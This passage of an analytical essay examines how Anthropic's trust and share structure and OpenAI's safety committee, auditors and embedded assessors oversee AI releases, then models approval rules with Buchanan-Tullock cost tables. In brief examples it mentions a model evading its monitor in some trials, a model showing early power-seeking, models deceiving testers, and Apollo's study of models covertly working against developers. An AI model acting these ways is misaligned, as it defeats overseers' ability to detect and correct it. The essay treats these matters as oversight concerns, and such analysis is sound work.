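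| T, a single share | The LTBT | Election and removal of the directors who form a majority of the board | No |

The founders also vote their Class F shares on the directors whom the trust does not elect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust and the founders together can therefore choose the entire board. In 2023 Anthropic created a seat for investors to fill so that their views would be directly represented, but its new investors have no such guarantee. Their combined votes come to 49.9%, and the founders keep 50.1% however many new Class A shares the company issues.

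Anthropic's largest partners have even less say. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But thezvi reports that both companies receive Class N shares, so they cannot press for an earlier release through ordinary stockholder votes. They can still apply pressure as suppliers and customers.

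Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder who remains in the group has one vote on how to use the Class F share, regardless of wealth. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote. Dario and Daniela Amodei need the support of two others. If the founders cannot form a majority, their votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders. For example, if one founder left and the other six split evenly, public investors would in effect decide the matter. The rule prevents deadlock and gives founders who want to keep control a reason to settle their differences.

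It is less certain how many directors the trust can choose freely. The Tech Portal reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. The prospectus states that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, and that these directors make up a majority of the board. thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others. The exact terms matter because the trust's majority is narrow. If it needed someone else's consent to fill one seat, it would control only three of the seven by itself.

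Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Both joined the board through the trust. Drug companies have long had to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell, but neither man has a background in AI safety research.

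The trust was meant to make Anthropic's board more independent. Because it controls a majority of the seats, however, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the exchange's usual rules, including one that requires the committee nominating new directors to be made up of independent directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior executive, on that committee.

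Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has ended, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms. KSL notes that companies once commonly staggered elections like this to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board in one year. The employees' Class E shares will also expire. thezvi concludes that the trust will then run Anthropic, but he expects the founders to stay in control until well after the point when the company expects AI to transform the world. If he is right, the trust would gain its fullest power after the decisions people most wanted it for.

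### Removing a director

The trust can remove its own directors without asking the founders or the public. It cannot remove Dario Amodei from the board, because Class F holds most of the votes for his seat. It also cannot dismiss him as chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but the board can. If all four Class T directors voted to replace him, he would lose his job, but he could remain a director for as long as four founders supported him. His successor would then have to work with him as a director and as a member of the group that elects three of the board's members.

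At OpenAI, the Foundation controls the company and can replace its directors. A charity has no stockholders who could vote out its directors, so the attorneys general are the main outside check on the Foundation's board. This gives the board more formal power over management than Anthropic's trust has. Formal power was not enough in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he returned within days.

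### Changing the overseers' powers

Anthropic expected to make mistakes in designing the trust and wanted to be able to correct them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend it. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, after which the trustees would have been seeking consent from people they had appointed. A supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

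Anthropic called the last option a failsafe and required larger supermajorities as the trust's power grew. It protects the company from trustees who act foolishly or forget their purpose, but investors could also use it to remove trustees' powers for doing their job and holding back a profitable model. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made this objection before the listing. The seriousness of the objection depended on the size of the supermajority and on who owned the shares, and the public knew neither.

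By October 2026 the failsafe was even harder for outsiders to find. loops examined the charter Anthropic had amended a few weeks earlier and found no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

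The listing gave insiders more of this power. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes may have less to gain personally from a quick release. But they work for the founders, which may discourage them from siding with the trust against the chief executive.

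OpenAI's obligations to California work differently, because OpenAI cannot change its agreement with the attorney general on its own. This protects better against a sudden reversal within the company. But a provision that turns out badly takes longer to correct, and a newly elected attorney general could agree to weaken a good one.

### Stopping a release

If a majority of the SSC believes OpenAI is about to release an unsafe model, the committee can use its authority under the memorandum to halt the release without first replacing a director or persuading the chief executive.

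Trustees at Anthropic who had the same worry would need to take more steps to act on it. According to Popular AI, the prospectus denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so the trustees would first have to persuade the directors to intervene. If the Class T directors refused, the trust could remove and replace them, but finding several competent directors takes much longer than a company may need to release a model. The new directors would then have to understand the dispute and outvote the rest of the board.

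The trust receives advance notice of certain steps. *loops* gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Both are hard to undo, so a warning beforehand is more useful than a right to complain later. But a launch to customers on Anthropic's own servers involves neither kind of transfer, so the trustees would need another way to learn that something was wrong with the model.

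Anthropic hoped that the trust would lead the board to hire and reward executives who evaluate models carefully, so that a bad release would rarely reach a vote. It never meant the trust to stop releases in an emergency. This approach may work well for problems that develop over years, but it offers little help if a careful executive makes one serious mistake the day before a launch.

### Choices in designing an oversight board

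In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier consider how a company could set up a board that reduces the risks from its AI. They divide the problem into the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making (including whether its decisions are binding) and resources. A company can get some of these right and still have a weak board. For example, ten distinguished scientists with a binding vote would achieve little if they had no staff and saw the test results only an hour before the launch.

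OpenAI gave the SSC a fairly narrow remit, safety and security, and eventually granted it binding power over individual releases. Anthropic gave its trust a much broader remit, ensuring that the company balances its investors' interests with everyone else's, but binding power only over appointments. A narrow remit makes it easier to tell whether members are doing their job, while a broad one lets them respond to dangers that nobody listed in advance. However, a broad remit also lets members justify almost any compromise.

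The legal structure determines who can hold the overseers to their purpose. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to pursue a stated aim instead of benefiting named people. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the lawyers involved as saying that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. If the trustees neglected the public, the parties able to take them to court would be Anthropic and its investors, who might not object to the neglect.

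OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved away from appointing their own staff to these bodies. OpenAI removed six insiders from its committee in 2024, and Anthropic requires trustees to be financially disinterested. Members' knowledge of AI varies. Christiano and Kolter can question an alignment argument in detail. thezvi regards Anthropic's LTBT as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members may be better at noticing when a chief executive is evading a question than at knowing which technical question to ask.

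### Whether the power to appoint is enough

Critics have reason to doubt that overseers with other jobs can keep up with a frontier developer. When OpenAI made the SSC independent, Kolter was running a university department. Narasimhan runs a large drug company while serving on Anthropic's two-person safety and risk committee. Such people are hard to intimidate because they do not need the position, but they have little time to read a long technical report before a meeting.

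These bodies also depend on management for most of their facts. OpenAI's leaders brief its Safety and Security Committee, although the committee also has regular contact with safety and security staff. A chief executive may be able to influence such a meeting without lying, by describing a disagreement among the staff as settled or putting it at the end of a long agenda.

A trust's power to appoint directors can change what people do even if the trust never uses it. Anthropic expected that answering to the trust would give directors an incentive to consider the public. A director who thinks the trust would remove her for approving a reckless release may vote against it, and a chief executive who expects to lose the vote may never propose the release. Outsiders would then see no removals or public quarrel, even though the trust had done what Anthropic wanted.

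This effect depends on directors believing that the trustees will find out and act. The seat that stayed empty from May until at least October is evidence against that belief. Filling it required no confrontation with the founders and would have restored the trust's majority while the company was preparing a listing that would reshape its governance. Trustees who are slow to make an ordinary appointment may be even slower to dismiss a director during a dispute. But they may have been unwilling to settle for a poor candidate, and a single vacancy is weak evidence of how they would act.

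Defenders of the founders' share can argue that it protects safety better than the trust does. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal gain from a higher share price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, and not to bend to "business or political pressure". Investors cannot vote him out for keeping that promise or for breaking it, so the founders' share makes Anthropic's safety depend more on the founders' judgement.

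Some commercial pressure also remains no matter who holds the voting rights. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. The company owes this money whether or not it releases its next model. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering brought in more, so it could afford to hold back a model for several months. Holding one back for years would be much harder, even if every trustee, director and founder agreed it was right.

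## How information reaches the overseers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release but depends on management for most of its facts about the model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) calls this a principal-agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives who manage that risk know much more about it and may tell directors what the directors seem to want to hear.

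Findings can also lose important details as they are summarized for directors, even when no one means to mislead. Suppose a tester finds that a model evaded its monitor in 3 of 200 trials. Her manager might write in a report that such failures are rare, and the directors might then read on a slide that the monitor performed well. Each version is defensible, but a director who sees only the slide has no reason to ask about the three trials.

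Overseers can get information without going through management by employing auditors who report to them, hearing from employees directly, or reading the findings of outside researchers.

### Auditors who report to the board

In corporate governance, internal audit is a team that evaluates how well its own company manages risk. It reports to the board, usually through an audit committee, and is independent of senior management. Its role comes from the "three lines" model, which most listed companies use. Operators make and sell the product and are ultimately responsible for its risks. Risk managers advise the operators, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Auditors stay out of daily operations and tell the board whether the operators and risk managers are doing their jobs.

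At OpenAI, the researchers who train a model are operators. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) most resembles the risk managers, because it examines the operators' evidence and advises management. If the SAG concluded that a model was below a capability threshold, an auditor would tell the board how much to trust that conclusion. The auditor might point out that the testers never tried training the model further, as an attacker could.

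Judging from public information, no frontier developer had an internal audit function when Schuett wrote. He argues that developers' own evaluations need checking because staff may not test for some abilities, and laboratory results may not hold in the real world. The people running the tests have often built the model and want to release it. Most tests also measure a model's behaviour without explaining it, which would make them unreliable if a model learned to deceive its testers. Auditors could read the documents, interview the people involved and attend the meetings where staff interpret results.

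They could also check whether a company follows its safety framework. Schuett expects that, because a pause is so expensive, staff will have a strong incentive to judge their safeguards adequate, and perhaps to treat the framework as a box-ticking exercise.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three subjects for such audits.

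| Subject | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Dangerous abilities, and whether tests and safeguards work | Fast | High |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, monitoring, incident response | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Release gates, escalation, powers to override | Slowest | Low |

Governance audits are the cheapest of these and disrupt releases least. They would also help with a weakness in OpenAI's process, where management can overrule the SAG without the public finding out. An auditor could count how often this happened and read management's recorded reasons without knowing much about training neural networks. But the auditor might also approve a process in which everyone followed the rules but relied on a bad test.

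The audits also have to keep up with the pace of model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come roughly every 110 days, so a company that audited its tests once a year would release about three models between audits. More frequent audits would give the board more recent evidence, but would also take more time from the development and safety staff who answer the auditors' questions.

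Auditors need sensitive technical information too, and each additional person with access is a security risk. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a permanent head of audit inside the company could bring in outside specialists and give them different levels of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves these choices to the developer. It requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

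Schuett accepts that audit would slow some decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4. If an auditor had found a serious flaw in the methods and the board had ordered a new assessment, the release might have come weeks or months later. He thinks such a delay would have been in society's interest and possibly in OpenAI's.

He also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence a formally independent audit team, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. A board can also suffer from "assurance fatigue" if it receives many uncoordinated reports from people who use the same words differently. Hiring an auditor therefore helps only if the directors have time to read the findings and someone has reconciled them with the other reports.

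### Employees who raise concerns

Auditors can miss a problem because they did not know to ask about it, whereas an employee may come across it during ordinary work. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Reporting the concern to a manager would not help, and going to the press might expose dangerous information. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could receive such reports, because they are independent of management but still inside the company.

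OpenAI has a poor record of letting employees share information. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Sam Altman said that in May 2024 the company removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and let it revoke stock options it had already granted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* also cites a Washington Post report that investigators gave employees no way to share relevant information in confidence during the investigation that preceded Altman's return to the board.

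California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects staff who handle the most serious safety risks from retaliation by developers if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. They may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share what comes through it with their directors at least once a quarter, so the board does not have to rely on executives to pass this information on. However, the Act does not list outside evaluators among those to whom staff may report.

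That omission matters because safety staff now work closely with evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who did so, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They responded with a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the company's Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety. The letter, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives their side of the dispute.

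Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies at the time, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood. Mikita Balesni worked with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she had asked the company to remove her access, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

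All three denied leaking information to the press. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

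OpenAI rejected this. Its research leaders said on 9 October an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. Their statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes in full, denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no more specific reasons.

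Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, so its silence about the details is weak evidence either way. The SSC is better placed to find out because it can require reports from the company. If it relied instead on the research leaders' statement, it would again be learning about a dispute from one of the parties.

The researchers' main worry was that their former colleagues would become afraid to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees who have to guess which messages broke the rules may stop talking to outside evaluators altogether. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. It also asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors.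 OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with assessors and that keeping models monitorable needed a commitment from the whole industry.

### Outside researchers on the premises

Developers have used outside testers for years, mostly to check particular claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence for claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. In response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reported testers' findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant".

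Outside reviewers can supply evidence to an internal oversight body. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, METR (2025) reviewed how the company had tested whether an attacker could make the model dangerous through further training. METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). But the review's scope was intentionally narrow, and METR had to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post about its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Readers of either account had to trust that OpenAI had not removed anything important.

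Embedded assessors can examine a company's systems as well as its models. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI for a pilot. CNA reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

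The two researchers found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. OpenAI told them it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and only a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. CNA does not report whether the SSC saw the full report.

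In a similar exercise at Anthropic, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring (METR, 2026). He found several new vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the main claims in the risk report Anthropic had published. METR later published more detailed findings. Both exercises suggest that a developer's overseers can learn something new about its safeguards from even a short visit by one or two people.

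### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI, matching a commitment by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. The table compares these agreements to Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

| Assessor | What it examines | Extent | A notable limit |
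|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI must attest to some findings from staff conversations |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour during training | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | No public results on models used only inside the company |
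| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own software | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access close to that of staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |

Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish a problem reported by an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule protects readers from rumours and OpenAI from careless remarks. But it works worst for problems that leave no documents, such as a manager's pressure on a tester to change a conclusion. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its findings.

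OpenAI also influences which employees Apollo hears from. According to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, the company approves certain staff in advance to talk to the assessors. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a manager might well stay silent under that rule.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon.

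OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

The critics are right about the wording of the promise, since an ordinary employee does not need permission to talk to a colleague. But access can be useful even when it is more limited than an employee's. METR may learn more from the records of one large training run than from months of reading Slack. A board that wants to know whether management is keeping its word has a more serious problem because, as thezvi observes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.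 Transluce's second visit would come closest, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results inform release decisions.

Anthropic's programme gives METR more freedom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that, outside the excluded categories, staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic cannot veto publication, though it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

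Only METR has this much access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a lower tier for narrow investigations, in which evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has lower-tier access while it reviews a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people at Anthropic would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Krell's industry sells this kind of testing, but the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach had the same problem. Mother Jones notes that its three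 researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or missing key details.

The comparison with banks is also imperfect because a bank does not choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors and can decline to invite them back.

### Bargaining over access

An outside assessor has to agree with the developer on what it may see, whom it may question and what it may publish. This negotiation is itself a decision cost, and it begins before anyone has examined a model. A Reuters report carried by CNA found that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The evaluators could not simply accept those terms, since information a company considers a trade secret may also be evidence about a model's risks.

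In a post that thezvi quotes, Balesni recalls seeing auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Despite the public promise, the parties still had to bargain over each system and each member of staff.

The November announcement came 65 days after Altman's pledge, which is more than half the time between models for a developer with a major release every 110 days. Anthropic's arrangement with METR was in place a month earlier, perhaps partly because METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and the two had less to work out.

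OpenAI negotiated different terms with each of its four assessors. Standard terms would let developers and assessors debate the main questions once instead of in every negotiation, much as a capability threshold does for staff inside a company. METR proposed standard terms in October, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. However, the industry might adopt a weak standard because it came first. OpenAI says it is sharing its protocols to advance discussion about norms, and a smaller developer could copy them and claim to follow accepted practice.

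Some bargaining continues after the contract is signed, because each redaction can be disputed. The Apollo terms that thezvi quotes include no arbiter for these disputes and rely on Apollo's right to tell readers what is missing. This is quick and takes little effort, but readers then know only that they lack some of the evidence. Most of these disputes are about what the public may see, and they need not limit what the board sees. OpenAI could give the SSC every assessor's unredacted report, since the directors on the SSC already handle the company's secrets.

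### The White House accord and audits required by law

OpenAI has tied its embedded assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

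These terms resemble part of the three lines model, with an outside firm doing some of the work of internal audit. The auditor would be most useful to the board committee if it reported to the committee directly, because if it reported to the chief executive, the committee would again depend on management to pass on bad news. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such committees, so the auditor is the more important addition for them.

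The accord is voluntary, so a company that found its auditor troublesome could stop cooperating without breaking the law. But Illinois now requires audits by law. That requirement settles whether a company must admit an auditor, though the company and the auditor may still disagree about what the auditor needs to see.

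## How decision costs grow with the number of parties

Each auditor, assessor or committee that a developer admits can put questions to its staff, and sometimes the developer also needs that party's agreement before it can act. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock considered how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. They weighed the external cost of other people's decisions against the decision cost of reaching agreement.

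### A model of the best approval rule

Under a k-of-n approval rule, a proposal passes once any k of the group's n members agree to it. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock imagine a member who has to choose k before knowing which proposals will come up. External cost, E(k), falls as k rises, because a proposal that needs more supporters is less likely to harm any given member. It reaches zero when k equals n, since nobody would knowingly agree to something that harms them. Decision cost, D(k), rises with k, because the proposal's supporters have more people to persuade. The best rule is the k that minimizes E(k) + D(k).

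External cost is highest when k is 1. If any resident of a town can order repairs to their own street and everyone pays through property tax, each resident gets most of the benefit but bears little of the cost, so the town spends too much on roads. A developer would have a similar problem if any member of staff could release a model in the company's name. Giving the decision to one named person does less damage, as Buchanan and Tullock note of a town that appoints a single road commissioner. OpenAI's rule, under which the chief executive or a designated person decides, is therefore safer than letting any one of n people decide, although both have very low decision costs.

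*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* predicts that D(k), the cost of reaching a decision that needs k of n votes, climbs steeply as k approaches n. If a launch needs five of nine votes and one member makes an unreasonable demand, the product team can seek another member's vote instead. If it needs all nine, nobody can replace that member. She might refuse to approve the launch until her own research group gets more computing power, and each of her colleagues could try the same thing, with the most stubborn gaining the most. The paper suggests that in a large group, the cost of bargaining under unanimity might approach infinity if it includes the value of agreements that the members never reach.

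In an invented example of how the two costs combine, a review body has nine members, E(k) = 2(9 − k)², and D(k) = k².

| Approvals needed (k) | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if external cost triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 16 | 66 | 166 |
| 5 | 32 | 25 | 57 | 121 |
| 6 | 18 | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| 7 | 8 | 49 | 57 | 73 |
| 8 | 2 | 64 | 66 | 70 |
| 9 | 0 | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The best rule is to require six of nine approvals. Going from five approvals to six lowers external cost by 14 and raises decision cost by 11, but a seventh approval would lower external cost by only 10 and raise decision cost by 13. If the models under review become more dangerous and external cost triples, the best rule rises to eight of nine. Unanimity becomes the best rule only if external cost grows to more than eight and a half times its original size. If only decision cost triples, the best rule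 falls to four of nine.

If external cost is a(n − k)² and decision cost is bk², setting the derivative of the total to zero gives a minimum at k = an/(a + b). For a given n, this depends only on the ratio of a to b, so multiplying both costs by ten doesn't change it. A company whose models become more dangerous and also harder to agree about might therefore keep the same rule.

Buchanan and Tullock drew their cost curves as illustrations, without data, and nobody appears to have measured either curve for an AI developer. A developer could estimate part of its decision cost by counting hours in meetings and days of waiting. External cost is much harder to estimate because it includes harm from releases that have not happened yet.

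In the model, a simple majority has no special status. The economist Dennis Mueller later gave a reason to treat it differently, which is described in *The Value of Formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, 2013). If four of nine members can pass a proposal, four could vote to release an AI model and the other five could then vote to withdraw it. Mueller therefore added a jump in decision cost for any rule that half the members or fewer can satisfy. But Dougherty and colleagues point out that some bodies avoid this problem. Four of the nine justices on the US Supreme Court can decide to hear a case, and the other five cannot reverse that decision. A review body could likewise let four of its nine members order another test, as long as the other five could not cancel it.

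The model has a more serious problem when applied to AI developers. Unanimity reduces external cost to zero only for people who have a vote, and members of the public usually have none. Buchanan and Tullock also assume that the people choosing the rule do not know which side they will take in future disputes. But a head of product who helps design a release committee knows that he will usually want to release, so he has a reason to prefer a small k even if the public would want a larger one.

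### Conversations, chance and bargaining

Agreement takes longer in a larger group partly because more pairs of people may need to talk to each other, and a group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If everyone must agree, a larger group is also more likely to include somebody who says no. The table assumes that each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing in each round.

| Members | Pairs who may need to talk | Conversations if everyone talks only to the chair | Chance that all agree in one round |
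|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 59% |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 35% |
| 20 | 190 | 19 | 12% |

Few committees need every pair of members to talk, so the number of pairs is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. In a committee of 20, a chair who speaks to each member separately reduces 190 conversations to 19. Dividing the committee into four groups of five leaves 46 pairs, 40 within the groups and 6 among the four spokespeople. In a written procedure, everyone comments on the same document and one editor reconciles the comments.

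All of these methods save time, but an objection can get lost on the way, as it can in a summary written for directors.

A chair can do less about the chance of disagreement. If each of n members agrees with probability p, the chance that all of them agree is pⁿ. When each member has a 90% chance of agreeing and every failed round is repeated with the same odds, five members will need 1.7 rounds on average and twenty will need about eight. Requiring only a majority nearly removes the problem, since at least three of five members will agree 99% of the time. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) notes that under majority rule, adding members makes failure less likely if each has a better than even chance of voting yes, and more likely otherwise.

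The formula also assumes that members decide independently. On a real review body, they read the same test results and listen to each other. If their answers always matched, the chance of agreement would stay at 90% however many members there were. Such a group would decide quickly, but its extra members would catch few extra mistakes.

Members bargain harder when a proposal's supporters cannot replace someone who refuses. Five people who must all agree will bargain harder than nine people of whom any five can approve a proposal, although a proposal needs five votes in both cases. Buchanan and Tullock illustrate this with towns where the owners of 20% of the property near a site can block an exception to the zoning rules. An exception needs the consent, spoken or silent, of owners of the other 80%. This is much easier to get than everyone's consent, because a stubborn owner who turns down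 compensation cannot be sure that enough neighbours will join the protest.

They also expect people to bargain harder when they differ from one another and know little about what the others would accept. In a safety review, outside experts and safety researchers can protect the public because they see a release differently from the product team, but that difference also makes it harder for the product team to reach agreement with them.

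Putting less at stake in each decision can reduce bargaining. Buchanan and Tullock describe two people trading apples for coconuts. Each small exchange that benefits both leaves less to gain from holding out over the next one. A developer can similarly approve a model for limited internal use, then for a few customers, and later for everyone. A reviewer who objects at one stage delays less, so the product team has less reason to fight her. But a series of small approvals may lead to a release that the reviewers would have refused as a single proposal.

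### Testing whether people hold out

Unanimity may not make people bargain harder, since a member might be more willing to agree to avoid being the one person who causes a proposal to fail. Miller and Vanberg tested this in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* with 48 students at Oxford, who divided £20 in groups of three. Each group voted on one member's proposed division, and if it failed, the money shrank by 10% before the next attempt. Half the students needed a majority to pass a proposal, and the other half needed unanimity.

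In Miller and Vanberg's experiment, three-person groups passed 87% of first proposals under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Some of this gap arises because unanimity requires three people to agree instead of two. But the students were also more likely to refuse a low offer under unanimity. When offered about the smallest share that theory predicted they would accept, roughly 30%, they refused 48% of the time under majority rule and 64% under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg suggest that a person who refuses under majority rule risks getting nothing in the next round, whereas under unanimity every later proposal still needs that person's vote.

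Unanimity also gave the students the protection that Buchanan and Tullock expected. Almost every proposal under unanimity gave each member at least 30% of the money. Under majority rule, more than three quarters of the proposals in the last ten periods gave one member nothing.

In their later experiment, Miller and Vanberg compared groups of three and seven, with 101 participants in all. This time each failure to agree halved the money.

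| Rule | First proposals passed, groups of three | First proposals passed, groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

Larger groups failed more often under both rules. Unanimity reduced the passage rate by 14 percentage points in groups of three and by 8 in groups of seven, although the researchers had expected a bigger drop in the larger groups.

These results also show that the independence formula can be far off. If 74% of proposals pass when two people besides the proposer have to agree, and those two decide independently, each has about an 86% chance of agreeing. With six people besides the proposer, about 41% of proposals should then pass, but 67% did. The people voting were all judging the same offer, so their votes were probably correlated, and the offers changed with the size of the group. A developer that used pⁿ to predict how often a larger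 safety panel would deadlock might therefore get a figure that is much too high.

Dividing money is a hard case because any pound one student gains must come from another. A safety reviewer who withholds approval may want only a better test, which could benefit everyone. The experiments are therefore more informative about disputes over staff, computing power or launch dates than about disagreements over evidence.

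### Veto players and the existing state

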